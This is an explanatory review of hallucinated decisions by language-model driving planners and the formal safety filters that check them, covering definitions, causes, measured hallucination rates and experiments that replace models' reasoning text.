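# Hallucination in language-model planning for autonomous vehicles, and the formal safety filters that constrain it

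## How does a language model drive a vehicle, and where does a safety filter sit?

Language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text they are given. Since about 2023, researchers have also used them to drive. The model receives a description or camera images of the road and outputs what the vehicle should do next. Sometimes that output is a hallucination, a decision that looks plausible but conflicts with the scene, the vehicle's abilities or the task. A safety filter is a separate component that checks each proposed action before it reaches the brakes, throttle and steering, and passes, alters or replaces it.

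### The driving chain

Most automated vehicles divide driving into four stages, which *A Survey on Large Language Model-empowered Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes. Perception finds the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. Prediction estimates where moving vehicles and pedestrians will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a route through the road network for the ego vehicle (the one under control), then a behaviour such as a lane change, then a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. Control operates the pedals and steering to follow that trajectory as closely as possible.

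Engineers usually train these stages separately and towards different objectives, which causes problems where one stage passes its output to the next. The alternative is an end-to-end system, a single network that maps sensor readings directly to a path or to commands. The first attempt dates from the 1980s. Such networks learn almost entirely from driving data, perform poorly in scenes that are rare in that data, and make decisions that are hard to explain. Language models are used in both designs, as the planner in the staged system and as the core of the network in the end-to-end system.

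### What the model puts out

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) sorts earlier systems by the form in which the language model expresses its decision. Suppose the model decides to speed up gently from 20 m/s. Most commonly, it outputs a high-level action, "accelerate, stay in lane", which conventional software turns into a trajectory. It can also list waypoints, positions the vehicle should pass through, such as 21 m ahead after one second and 44 m after two. More directly, it can output a control signal, here an acceleration of 2 m/s². In other systems, a conventional controller drives the vehicle and the model adjusts the controller's parameters, such as the target speed. In a few, the model writes code that does the planning.

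The model's role determines how much of the conventional control system remains between it and the wheels. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) rank the possible roles by how close they are to the fast control loop. At the furthest, the model only interprets instructions; closer in, it sets goals and limits for a controller; at the closest, it emits the actions itself. As the model moves closer to the loop, engineers can prove less about the vehicle's behaviour without an outside check.

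Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and text and output actions or trajectories, are among the language models that work closest to the vehicle's controls. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one. It takes images from several cameras, the vehicle's own recent motion and, optionally, text such as a navigation instruction. The model first writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes in the scene. A second network, the action expert, then produces 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature (how tightly the path bends) for each tenth of a second. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert starts from random noise and refines it in steps, using the first network's internal record of the scene and the explanation. Simple equations of motion turn the resulting pairs into a trajectory a little over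 six seconds long. NVIDIA's engineers chose this method because writing waypoints as text is slow and text has no built-in geometry to rule out a path that no car could follow.

### Why developers want such models, and what they lack

The main hope is that a model with general knowledge might respond sensibly to rare scenes that no driving dataset contains. There is some evidence for this. *Alpamayo-R1* reports 35% fewer departures from the road and 25% fewer close encounters in simulation than a version that output trajectories without reasoning. Language also lets a passenger give instructions. The prompt in Lin and colleagues' system has a slot for commands such as "drive faster".

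The model's readable reasons are also useful, though less than they seem. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 130 methods for reasoning in driving models in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* and found that the weak point of written reasoning is its link to the action. A model may describe the scene correctly and still output a poor trajectory, or the text may be a rationalisation of an action that a separate part of the network produced. An engineer who reads a sound explanation therefore may not have learned anything about the manoeuvre.

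The models lack a grasp of vehicle dynamics, meaning how speed, tyre grip and steering limits restrict what a car can do next. Lin and colleagues note that models which generate waypoints directly tend to produce trajectories that a vehicle cannot drive. General-purpose models are also slow to respond. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, running in the cloud, took 5.56 seconds on average to answer, and a small Qwen3 model on a desktop computer took 0.67 seconds. A car at 20 m/s would travel 111 m before the first answer and 13 m before the second. Purpose-built models have largely solved this problem. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a response time of 99 milliseconds on the vehicle, during which the same car would travel about 2 m.

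The models also lack calibrated confidence, which faster hardware does not fix. A calibrated model that reports 90% certainty is right nine times out of ten. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, observe that a learned driving policy keeps issuing commands as usual outside its training conditions, and nothing in the commands shows that the conditions are unfamiliar.

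### A car-following case

In a simple example of the problem, the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 30 m behind a car that is holding the same speed. The planner, a language model, outputs a false statement that the car ahead is pulling away, along with a command to accelerate at 2 m/s².

If the ego vehicle keeps following the command, the gap after t seconds is 30 − t² metres. The gap shrinks slowly at first, to 29 m after one second and 26 m after two. It reaches zero after about 5.5 seconds, when the ego vehicle is doing 31 m/s and closing at 11 m/s. In the tests above, GPT-4o took slightly longer than that on average to answer, so a vehicle that held each command until the next one arrived would crash before the model could correct its mistake. If the car ahead braked, the crash would come much sooner.

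### The parts of a safety filter

A filtered vehicle has a proposer, a check and a fail-safe manoeuvre. The proposer is the planner, here the language model. The check tests each proposed action against a mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings. If no proposed action passes, the vehicle carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre, a prepared action that is usually braking to a stop. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), the standard review of the subject, calls the check a safety monitor and the fail-safe manoeuvre a fallback policy. It leaves the proposer outside the filter and counts the rule for what happens after a failed check as a separate part.

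The check must establish that the fail-safe manoeuvre would still work after the proposed action. In the car-following case, no collision occurs in the first second, so a check for immediate collisions would approve the order to accelerate, and would keep approving it until braking no longer helped. If the fail-safe manoeuvre would still work after the action, the vehicle carries out the action. If not, the vehicle immediately starts the fail-safe manoeuvre, which the previous round of checking has already shown to work from where the vehicle is now. Each round therefore begins with a working fail-safe manoeuvre, though the vehicle may never use it.

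The manoeuvre must also end in a state the vehicle can stay in, which engineers call a minimal-risk condition. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the vehicle must reach this condition in finite time and obey the safety constraints on the way. On a highway, the vehicle might pull over to the shoulder and stop.

Filters differ in what they do with an action that fails. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three approaches, and the car-following case shows each of them:

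- A filter that rejects discards the order to accelerate and substitutes a safe action, typically the fail-safe manoeuvre. The ego vehicle brakes.
- A filter that corrects looks for the command closest to the proposed one that passes the check. Instead of 2 m/s² the vehicle might get a gentler acceleration or light braking, depending on how much room the check demands.
- A filter that chooses lets through only an action from a set of safe ones. In the strict version the filter works out the safe actions first and the planner picks among them. Lin and colleagues reverse the order: the language model ranks three candidates, say "accelerate", "keep speed" and "decelerate", and the vehicle takes the first that passes. If none does, it falls back on the fail-safe manoeuvre.

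Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. All kept the system safe, and rejection gave the best task performance on average. I would not assume that ranking holds on the road, where a sudden switch to braking causes problems for passengers and the car behind. Hsu and colleagues point out that a filter which switches abruptly can chatter, turning its override on and off repeatedly when the planner keeps choosing actions close to the limit. Correction is smoother, but it needs a measure of distance between actions. Such a measure exists for accelerations but not for "keep lane" and "change lane", so a planner that outputs high-level actions fits more naturally with a filter that rejects or chooses.

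### State, safe set and forward invariance

The theory behind these filters rests on a few definitions. The state is the list of quantities that suffice to predict what happens next. In the car-following case it consists of the gap d, the ego vehicle's speed v and the speed w of the car ahead:

x = (d, v, w) = (30 m, 20 m/s, 20 m/s)

The safe set is the set of states that count as safe. Engineers often describe it by a function h that measures the remaining margin and turns negative when there is none:

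C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

Forward invariance is the property that a system which starts in the safe set stays in it:

if x(0) is in C, then x(t) is in C for all t ≥ 0

A state can be free of collision and still lie outside the safe set. A car doing 20 m/s two metres behind a stationary lorry has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent a crash. The safe set must therefore exclude every state from which a crash is unavoidable, and it is forward invariant only if, from every state in it, some available command keeps the vehicle inside. A safe set is easy to find, since a car that stays parked in an empty car park is safe, but it is hard to find one large enough to drive in. Hsu and colleagues recall early prototypes that could not secure a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

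### What a formal guarantee says

A formal guarantee is a conditional theorem. The theorem that Hsu and colleagues prove for filters in general is roughly that the vehicle never enters a failure state, whatever the planner proposes, if two conditions hold. The mathematical model must cover everything the vehicle and its surroundings can do, and the fail-safe manoeuvre must pass the check at the start.

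Filters are appealing for language models because the theorem assumes nothing about the planner, so nobody has to show that it hallucinates rarely. But the filter needs facts from a source other than the planner. It can catch the false claim about the car ahead if it measures the gap and both speeds with radar, but not if it takes those speeds from the language model's description.

A safety guarantee can be robust or probabilistic. A robust guarantee covers every disturbance within stated bounds. If F is the set of failure states and D is the set of permitted disturbances, the state x(t) stays outside F at all times for every disturbance in D. In the car-following case, the disturbance is whatever the car ahead does, and the bound might be the hardest braking that the designers consider possible. Under a probabilistic guarantee, the probability of never entering F is at least 1 − δ, where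 δ is a small number that the designers choose, so a crash can happen even when all the assumptions hold. Hsu and colleagues think this form suits a robot vacuum cleaner better than a car, because the dangerous events on roads are often the improbable ones. However, a robust guarantee can make the vehicle overly cautious if it is based on wide bounds on other drivers' behaviour.

The filter's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which its assumptions hold. Borquez and Fisac used simulated racing cars to show what can happen outside that domain. With the grip that the filter assumed, the unfiltered policy crashed in 45 of 60 laps and the filtered one in none. The researchers then lowered the grip without updating the filter. A car whose filter was tuned to intervene late crashed in 10 of 60 laps, while one whose filter was tuned to intervene early still completed them all.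 The theorem no longer covered either car, and the second avoided crashing because its filter left more margin.

The safety filters in use differ mainly in their method of checking, which may be written traffic rules, reachability analysis, control barrier functions, or statistical and learned tests. All of them depend on practical conditions listed in *Physical AI* (2026), including up-to-date estimates of the state, a corrective action the vehicle can perform, and a fallback for when the computation fails.

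### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Researchers test planners and filters in two ways. An open-loop test compares the planner's output with recorded driving. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change what happens next. Researchers often use nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives, mostly for open-loop tests of planning. They also often use two simulators that allow closed-loop tests. highway-env is a simple simulator of multi-lane highway traffic, in which the vehicle picks actions such as "faster" or "lane left". CARLA is more detailed and is built around urban streets.

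If the recorded driver in the car-following case held 20 m/s, the planner's trajectory would be 9 m ahead of the recorded one after three seconds, with the car in front still 21 m away. A three-second open-loop test would show a large position error (good planners on nuScenes average well under a metre) but no collision. A six-second closed-loop test would end in a crash. Tang and colleagues note that errors can also compound, because each action changes the model's next input.

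Lin and colleagues got very different results from open-loop and closed-loop tests. In the open-loop test on recorded traffic, at least one of GPT-4o's three ranked actions passed the check in 99.8% of scenes. In the closed-loop test in dense simulated traffic on highway-env, a version of the filter that predicted only the most likely behaviour of other cars and did not check traffic rules completed 22 of 30 runs (73.3%) without a collision. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the scenes differed. The open-loop check also used the other cars' recorded future movements as its predictions, so it had no prediction error.

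## What counts as a hallucinated driving decision?

In chatbot research, a hallucination is fluent text that is false. A driving model also outputs plans and commands, and a command such as "accelerate at 2 m/s²" is neither true nor false. Some researchers have therefore widened the definition to cover decisions, while others apply it only to a model's claims about the scene.

### A broad definition with four measures

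The wider definition comes from *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (2024), a review by Chakraborty and co-authors. Foundation models are large models, including language models, that learn from broad data and then serve many different tasks. Under this definition, a hallucination is an output that looks plausible but conflicts with constraints, departs from the behaviour wanted in deployment, or has nothing to do with the task. An output y is a hallucination if

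plausible(y) and [not consistent(y) or not desired(y) or not relevant(y)]

The developer supplies the constraints, the desired behaviour and the relevant topics, so the same output can be a hallucination in one vehicle and not in another. The review explains the four measures for planning and control in general. Applied to driving, they might work like this:

| Measure | Driving plan | Control command |
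|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The plan must be feasible. "Move into the left lane" fails on a road with one lane. | The vehicle must be able to perform the command. Braking at 15 m/s² fails, because ordinary tyres on a dry road manage about 10 m/s² at best. |
| Desired behaviour | The plan should score well on whatever the developer values, such as safety, time and comfort. Waiting behind a parked car fails if the next lane is free. | The command should carry out the plan efficiently. Alternating between 2 and −2 m/s² to hold a steady speed fails. |
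| Relevancy | The plan should contain no unnecessary steps. A detour that nobody asked for fails. | The command should serve the plan. Steering towards an exit that is not on the route fails. |
| Plausibility | The plan reads as a reasonable attempt to reach the destination. | The number has the right format and an ordinary size. |

A hallucination passes the plausibility measure and fails at least one of the others. An order to accelerate at 2,000 m/s² doesn't count, because it is obviously impossible and a simple range check would discard it. The plausibility measure is less useful for commands than for plans, because almost any number in the normal range looks believable.

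In the car-following case, the ego vehicle can accelerate at 2 m/s² as ordered, so the command is consistent with its abilities. The command counts as a hallucination only if the developer has also listed a constraint, such as a minimum following distance, or included collision avoidance in the desired behaviour. Any sensible developer would do so, but someone has to write the requirement down precisely, and a safety filter also needs a precise requirement.

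### Hallucination as a claim without grounding

Work on vision-language models, which take in images and text and output text, mostly uses a narrower definition. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Long, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as false details not grounded in the visual input. Its examples are a stopped vehicle described as moving and pedestrians who do not exist.

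A separate group, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, wrote a version that a program can check. They studied household robots, whose language model receives a task and a list of the objects in the scene. If O is the set of objects present and S the set of states those objects can take, then for an input x and an output y:

H(x, y) = 1 if y mentions an object outside O or a state outside S, and 0 otherwise

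A model's claim about a scene can be true without being grounded in what the cameras show. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests for this by asking each question about a recorded scene twice, once with enough camera images to answer it and once with necessary evidence missing, such as the earlier frames that would show whether a car is moving. When evidence is missing, the model should abstain, and even a correct answer counts as a failure because the images don't support it. This matters for driving because a planner that correctly guesses what is behind one parked van may guess wrongly at the next.

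Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, compare outputs with the truth instead. Two people listed the road users and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime images from nuScenes, and any difference between their list G and the model's list L counts as hallucination:

H = |L∖G| + |G∖L|, and the rate is H / |G∪L|

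Suppose two cars and a pedestrian are on the road, and the model lists one car and a bicycle. The model has invented the bicycle and omitted a car and the pedestrian. That makes three errors among the four objects that are on the road or in the model's list, a rate of 75%. The *HEAL* formula would count only the bicycle, because it covers only what the output mentions.

### Kinds of hallucinated decision

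No single study lists every kind of mistake that researchers have called a hallucination in driving, but most fall under one of these headings:

- Invented object. On an empty suburban road in the CARLA simulator, Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, described speed bumps and animals that were not there. It failed to finish the route in all four trials, as Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *VLADriveBench*. The model had learned from real footage, so such inventions may be rarer on real roads.
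- Missed object. A planner describes the parked cars correctly and leaves out the pedestrian stepping out between them. All three models that Mahawatta Dona and colleagues tested missed objects more often than they invented them.
- False state. The object exists, but the model gets its condition wrong, for example by reading a red light as green. The false statement in the car-following case, that the car ahead is pulling away, belongs here.
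- Physically impossible manoeuvre. A planner orders a turn with a radius of 10 m at 20 m/s. The sideways acceleration would be v²/r = 400/10 = 40 m/s², about four times what the tyres can provide.
- Invented rule or permission. A planner enters a bus lane on the grounds that private cars may use it after six o'clock, though no sign or law allows this. Comparing the output with the objects in the scene would not expose the mistake, since the bus lane is real.
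- Stated reason that does not match the action. A planner writes that it will move right around some roadworks and outputs a path that goes left. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found that Alpamayo 1.5 followed its stated direction in fewer than half of the scenes where it gave one. Either the reason or the path may be the correct one.

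Mahawatta Dona and colleagues use a shorter list for automotive work: invented objects, missed objects and refusals, in which a model declines to process an image for no reason the researchers could identify. Refusal is an odd item on this list because it contains no claim. In a vehicle, a refusal leaves the filter with no command to check, so the filter must start the fail-safe manoeuvre.

A refusal should count as a fault only when it is unwarranted. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das treat abstention as the right response when the images do not provide enough information to answer the question, and they count unnecessary abstentions separately.

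### Proposed causes

The 2024 review describes the explanations for hallucination as speculation, though later experiments support some of them. The most basic concerns training. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability it assigns to a whole output y given an input x is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

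Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the text in its training data, so it rewards truth only to the extent that this text was true and matched its image. Further training to complete tasks can make hallucination worse. In *HEAL*, the models struggled to reject tasks that the scene made impossible, and often planned with objects that were not there.

A related explanation is that language priors, meaning expectations learned from text, override the image. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. When they repeated the questions with a blank image, the models still gave confident driving decisions. Some models leaned towards "yes", where a wrong answer can invent a hazard, and others towards "no", where it can suppress a warning.

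In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on images with added glare, fog, motion blur or lens obstructions and found a somewhat milder problem. The models still made some use of the degraded images, but their confidence did not reliably indicate whether their answers were right.

An early error can also lead to later ones. During training, the model predicts each token from correct preceding text, but on the road it predicts from its own output, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything after it. ORION, another driving model, is exposed to this problem because it describes the scene, lists the important objects and then states a driving decision, using each answer as input for the next. If it lists a car that does not exist, that car becomes part of the input for its decision.

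*Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) identifies a cause of impossible manoeuvres that would remain even if the model had perfect information about the scene. It applies to models that, like Alpamayo-R1, turn random noise into a trajectory, and in which a small change in the noise produces a small change in the path. If an obstacle stands in the middle of the road with room to pass on either side, some noise values give a path to the left and others a path to the right. Some values between them must then give a path straight into the obstacle.

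Soh and Lim prove that the probability of generating an unsafe path between the safe routes is above zero, and they give a lower bound that grows with W/L. Here 2W is the smallest distance between the safe routes, and L is the most the path can shift per unit of noise. For two equally likely routes that lie 2 m apart at the obstacle, a maximum shift of 10 m per unit of noise means that at least about 8% of samples hit the obstacle. With a maximum shift of 80 m, the bound falls to about 1%. More training data does not remove the problem unless the model drops one of the routes or changes more abruptly between them. A model could instead choose "left" or "right" before it generates the path, but then safety depends on that choice being sound.

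### Hallucination, planning error and hazard

The broad definition counts every plausible-looking violation of a constraint as a hallucination. Suppose the planner reads the gap and both speeds correctly, then closes to 12 m behind the car ahead at 20 m/s so that nobody can cut in. If the car ahead brakes hard, the ego vehicle covers 20 m in the first second, perhaps before its own brakes have taken effect. The plan violates any reasonable following distance, so it counts as a hallucination, yet the planner got no fact about the scene wrong. It chose to tailgate, as human drivers do every day. The label therefore doesn't help an engineer determine whether better image understanding would fix the problem.

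Other broad definitions give stranger results when applied to driving. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), which deals with tasks such as recovering from computer break-ins, calls an action hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time left to finish the task. This definition would include a wrong turn but exclude running a red light at an empty crossing. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, describes hallucinations as errors that often arise spontaneously inside the system. That may be right, but a log of the car's commands does not show where an error arose.

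The narrow definition has the opposite fault. A planner can describe a bend correctly and then order the 40 m/s² turn without making any ungrounded claim. The definition also misses bad plans that involve only real objects. In one *HEAL* test, models received an instruction to turn on a washing machine that was not in the scene, and they turned on the shower instead. The formula did not count this as a hallucination because the shower existed.

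For driving, it makes sense to distinguish hallucinated decisions from planning errors and hazards. A planning error is a poor choice, such as tailgating, made from correct facts. A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, whatever its cause.

In practice, hallucination is hard to distinguish from planning error. A planner that brakes too late may have misread the distance or weighed the risk badly, and the command looks the same in both cases.

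Hazards cut across both. In the car-following case, the description and the action can each be right or wrong:

| | Safe action | Dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| True description: "the car ahead is holding its speed" | The ego vehicle holds 20 m/s. | The ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² and closes the gap. |
| False description: "the car ahead is pulling away" | The ego vehicle holds 20 m/s anyway, and the hallucination does no harm. | The ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² and closes the gap. |

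A false description is harmless when the action does not depend on it. ORION often describes cars that do not exist, but Nguyen, Guo and colleagues found that the effect of its text on the path has little to do with what the text means. Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its text, so a false sentence is more dangerous there. The danger also depends on traffic. Braking for an imaginary animal does no harm on an empty road, but it might cause a crash if a lorry is close behind.

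A model can also plan a dangerous action after describing the scene correctly. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu and Rao (2026) compared models' answers to questions about cause and effect in driving scenes with the accuracy of their trajectories, and found no statistical correlation across models. Making a model's descriptions more truthful may therefore do little to improve its driving.

### Judging the action, whatever its cause

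A safety filter checks the model's proposed action but not its explanation for that action. Soh and Lim's test for an action hallucination does the same. Their function f(s, a) equals 1 if action a, taken from state s, respects every physical and environmental constraint, and 0 otherwise.

Engineers don't need to agree on a definition of hallucination to use a safety filter. The filter blocks an unsafe command to accelerate whether it came from a false claim about the car ahead, a misjudged risk or an unlucky noise value. It doesn't need access to the model's text, and it ignores hallucinations that don't lead to unsafe commands, so the vehicle does not brake every time the model writes something false.

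However, the filter provides little information about what went wrong. A log of rejected commands shows that the planner repeatedly issues commands for dangerous accelerations, but not whether the error is in reading the images, in the written reasoning or in the step that produces the path. The filter also gives no warning when a planner holds a safe speed for a false reason, even though the planner may issue a dangerous command in the next scene.

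Some wrong decisions also pass the check. A wrong turn, for example, can be safe. If the filter's own fail-safe manoeuvre is braking to a stop, an order to stop for an imaginary animal is hard to reject unless the check also covers the traffic behind. Missed objects are more serious. In Soh and Lim's function, s is the true state of the world, but a real filter has only an estimate from sensors. If the planner and the filter rely on the same faulty detection, and it omits a pedestrian, the filter will approve a path through that pedestrian.

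## How often do driving models hallucinate, and does it change what the vehicle does?

A false statement in a model's written reasoning is dangerous only if it changes the vehicle's path. Researchers have therefore measured how often the reasoning is false and whether the path changes when they rewrite it. The share of false descriptions ranges from zero to 72%, depending on the model, the scene and the distance to the relevant object. The effect of rewriting the reasoning on the path also varies between models, and published experiments on Alpamayo 1.5 have produced conflicting results.

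### How the text reaches the path

Most of the evidence concerns ORION, AutoVLA and the Alpamayo models, which connect text to path in different ways.

ORION runs its language model four times for every driving step. The first three runs produce a scene description, an object list and a driving decision. The fourth run takes the camera images and all three answers and condenses them into a planning token, which is a list of numbers. A separate network generates the trajectory from this token and does not receive the text of the answers.

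AutoVLA's vocabulary contains ordinary words and action tokens, and each action token stands for a short piece of movement. The model writes its reasoning and then continues with action tokens, predicting each one from everything before it. It has no separate trajectory network.

Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 each write a single sentence, which the model's action expert uses along with the images. According to Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger language model, more training data and an extra round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make its actions match its text.

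In all these designs, images can influence the path without passing through the text, so a model can learn to drive from the images while its sentences have little effect. Tang and colleagues add that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. A faster model may keep the driving skill it gained from training on explanations but lose the link between explanation and action.

### How often the descriptions are false

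For *VLADriveBench*, published in June 2026, a team at Uber AV Labs built scenes in CARLA that each contain exactly one thing the driver must notice: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. The scenes have clear weather and no other traffic. ORION and the two Alpamayo models drove each scene three times, at no more than 8.5 m/s.

Three general-purpose language models (GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 2.5) then checked each description against the object's true type and position, and decided by majority vote whether it contained anything invented. A person independently labelled 200 samples. Their agreement with the majority vote, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for complete agreement), was above 0.94 for every kind of label.

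The table gives the percentage of descriptions with a hallucination, rounded to whole numbers, when the object was more than 20 m, 10 to 20 m, and less than 10 m away. A dash means there were too few observations.

| Scene | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 72 / 60 / 50 | 21 / 20 / 19 | 19 / 18 / 17 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 36 / 55 / 32 | 3 / 2 / 2 | 4 / 2 / 4 |
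| Stopped car in the lane | 31 / 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / – |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 31 / 39 / 2 | 0 / 40 / 35 | 1 / 12 / 22 |
| Red light | 9 / 2 / 14 | 14 / 18 / 6 | 11 / 11 / 4 |
| Green light | 22 / 12 / 7 | 8 / 18 / 4 | 8 / 15 / 2 |
| Stop sign | 27 / 0 / 3 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

The paper's main text gives ORION's hallucination rate in pedestrian scenes as 60 to 72%, compared with 3 to 21% for the Alpamayo models. ORION's range holds only for pedestrians in the lane more than 10 m away. Its rate for crossing pedestrians is lower, though still far above Alpamayo's.

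ORION's hallucinations are mostly vehicles that don't exist. It listed a car at one fixed point, 30 m straight ahead, so often that the researchers removed this error before counting. If they had included it, ORION's object lists alone would be wrong in 84% of cases with a crossing pedestrian. The Alpamayo models more often get a real object's behaviour wrong. For example, when a car was parked in the next lane, they wrote that a white sedan was overtaking.

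These percentages are shares of descriptions, and a single drive produces dozens of descriptions. Even a 2% rate could therefore put a false description into many drives, although a model may repeat one mistake several times in a row, which would concentrate the errors in fewer drives.

Missed objects are counted separately. When a pedestrian was in the lane 10 to 20 m ahead, ORION mentioned the pedestrian only 25% of the time, and the Alpamayo models about 75%. A car travelling at 8.5 m/s covers those 10 m in 1.2 seconds. ORION was better at mentioning traffic lights, but within 10 m of a red light it got the colour right in only 54% of its mentions. Alpamayo 1.5 named the colour correctly more than 80% of the time at every distance.

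The team also read 126 of ORION's three-part answers by hand and found that 14.3% contradicted themselves (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 21.5%). In one answer, the object list puts a stationary car directly in front, but the driving decision cites the absence of other vehicles. The rate for Alpamayo was below 0.2%, partly because it writes a single sentence, which has less room for contradiction than three answers.

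The comparison between models is not entirely fair, because ORION's training data came from CARLA, whereas the simulator was unfamiliar to the Alpamayo models.

*HCRMP* (Chen, Leng and colleagues, 2025) reported that 57.95% of outputs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, were free of hallucination across five tests of understanding a scene and responding to it. The paper gives neither the number of cases nor the method of labelling, so the figure is useful only as an example of how loosely researchers used to measure hallucination. It can't be applied to later models or models trained to drive.

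### Replacing the model's reasoning

A simple way to test whether a model acts on its text is to check whether the car slows down when the model writes "slow down". ORION looked much better on this test, with its text and speed agreeing in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on scene and distance. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell to 13% at 10 to 20 m from a stopped car. Much of the mismatch arose because the Alpamayo models braked early and then kept writing that the car should slow down when it was already crawling.

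Agreement between the text and the action doesn't show that the text caused the action, since both may follow from the same image. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues therefore replaced the text and changed nothing else. As a control, they fed each model its own text back through the same procedure, and the path did not change beyond numerical noise.

ORION's path responded to new text, though not to its meaning. On an empty city street, ORION had written a description that made the car brake. The researchers inserted that description at every step of another drive, and it shortened the path planned for the next three seconds by 0.44 m on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the single word "depicts", repeated to the same length, shortened it by 0.85 m.

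Some responses were the opposite of what the inserted text called for. When the text described a pedestrian in the lane and called for a stop, ORION drove down the empty street at an average of 8.2 m/s, compared with 6.5 m/s when it used its own text. Inserted text about an animal or a red light also made it drive faster.

Alpamayo 1.5 changed its driving in the direction that the inserted text called for. On an empty street with a green light, the researchers inserted a sentence telling it to stop for a stationary car in the lane. The vehicle was 2.1 m behind a run without the sentence after two seconds, 10.2 m behind after four seconds, and 20.1 m behind after 5.9 seconds (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 23.0 m). Steady braking at a little over 1 m/s² would produce about the same gap. A sentence about an imaginary pedestrian put the vehicle 14.9 m behind.

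Inserting a sentence that told Alpamayo 1.5 to accelerate had no measurable effect on the distance it covered on a clear street. But when there was a real pedestrian near the kerb, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials with the same sentence inserted. When the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane, it hit them in three of four. Without the sentence, the car stopped every time. The sentence had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane.

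In these tests, a false claim that the road was clear did harm by preventing braking. In the car-following case, if the planner behaved like Alpamayo 1.5, the false statement that the car ahead is pulling away might add little speed while traffic flows and matter most when that car brakes. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to a car in its lane despite the false text, but a stationary car at city speed is an easier case than a moving car whose speed the model has misjudged.

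Alpamayo-R1 responded in the same direction as the newer Alpamayo 1.5, but three to five times more weakly. The researchers attribute the difference to Alpamayo 1.5's reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but Alpamayo 1.5 also uses a different language model and more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

CARLA's unfamiliar images probably made Alpamayo rely more on its text. The Uber team treats the measured effects as upper limits but expects their direction to hold on real roads.

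### Experiments on recorded driving

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu and Rao, September 2026) ran a similar replacement test and got a different result. It used one recorded nuScenes scene in which the ego vehicle accelerates through a green light, and gave Alpamayo 1.5 and another driving model, OpenREAD, five conflicting explanations in turn: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate through, turn left, and turn right. If the text mattered, each model's five paths should have diverged.

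Alpamayo 1.5 produced nearly the same path every time, even when the researchers hid the images and the record of the vehicle's recent motion. OpenREAD's paths stayed close together until the researchers hid the images, and they varied even more when the researchers also hid the motion record. Removing all the text barely changed Alpamayo's path when the model still had the images and motion record.

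A larger test in the same benchmark changed the question instead of the model's reasoning. Each model had to give the path the vehicle would take if, for example, the light were red, in 1,000 cases where the right path would differ from the recorded one. ORION gave essentially the same path as before in 98.7% of cases, and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 34.0%. Changed paths were often wrong, however, and only 16.8% of Alpamayo's answers counted as a meaningful change in the right direction. The figure for the best model, WiseAD, was 48.7%.

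Manalu and colleagues covered far more ground in October 2026, with 799 scenes from nuScenes and 349 events from NVIDIA's own collection of real driving. They edited each model's reasoning in several ways, for instance by reversing the decision, borrowing a decision from another scene or deleting the text. Any rewording can disturb a network slightly, so they also wrote a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

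effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. For comparison, the researchers blanked out the cameras and measured how far the path moved.

For Alpamayo 1.5, edits to the text that changed the decision moved the path by 0.48 to 0.64 m, or 14 to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the text moved it by only 0.005 m. A wrong sentence apparently affects the model's driving much more than a missing one.

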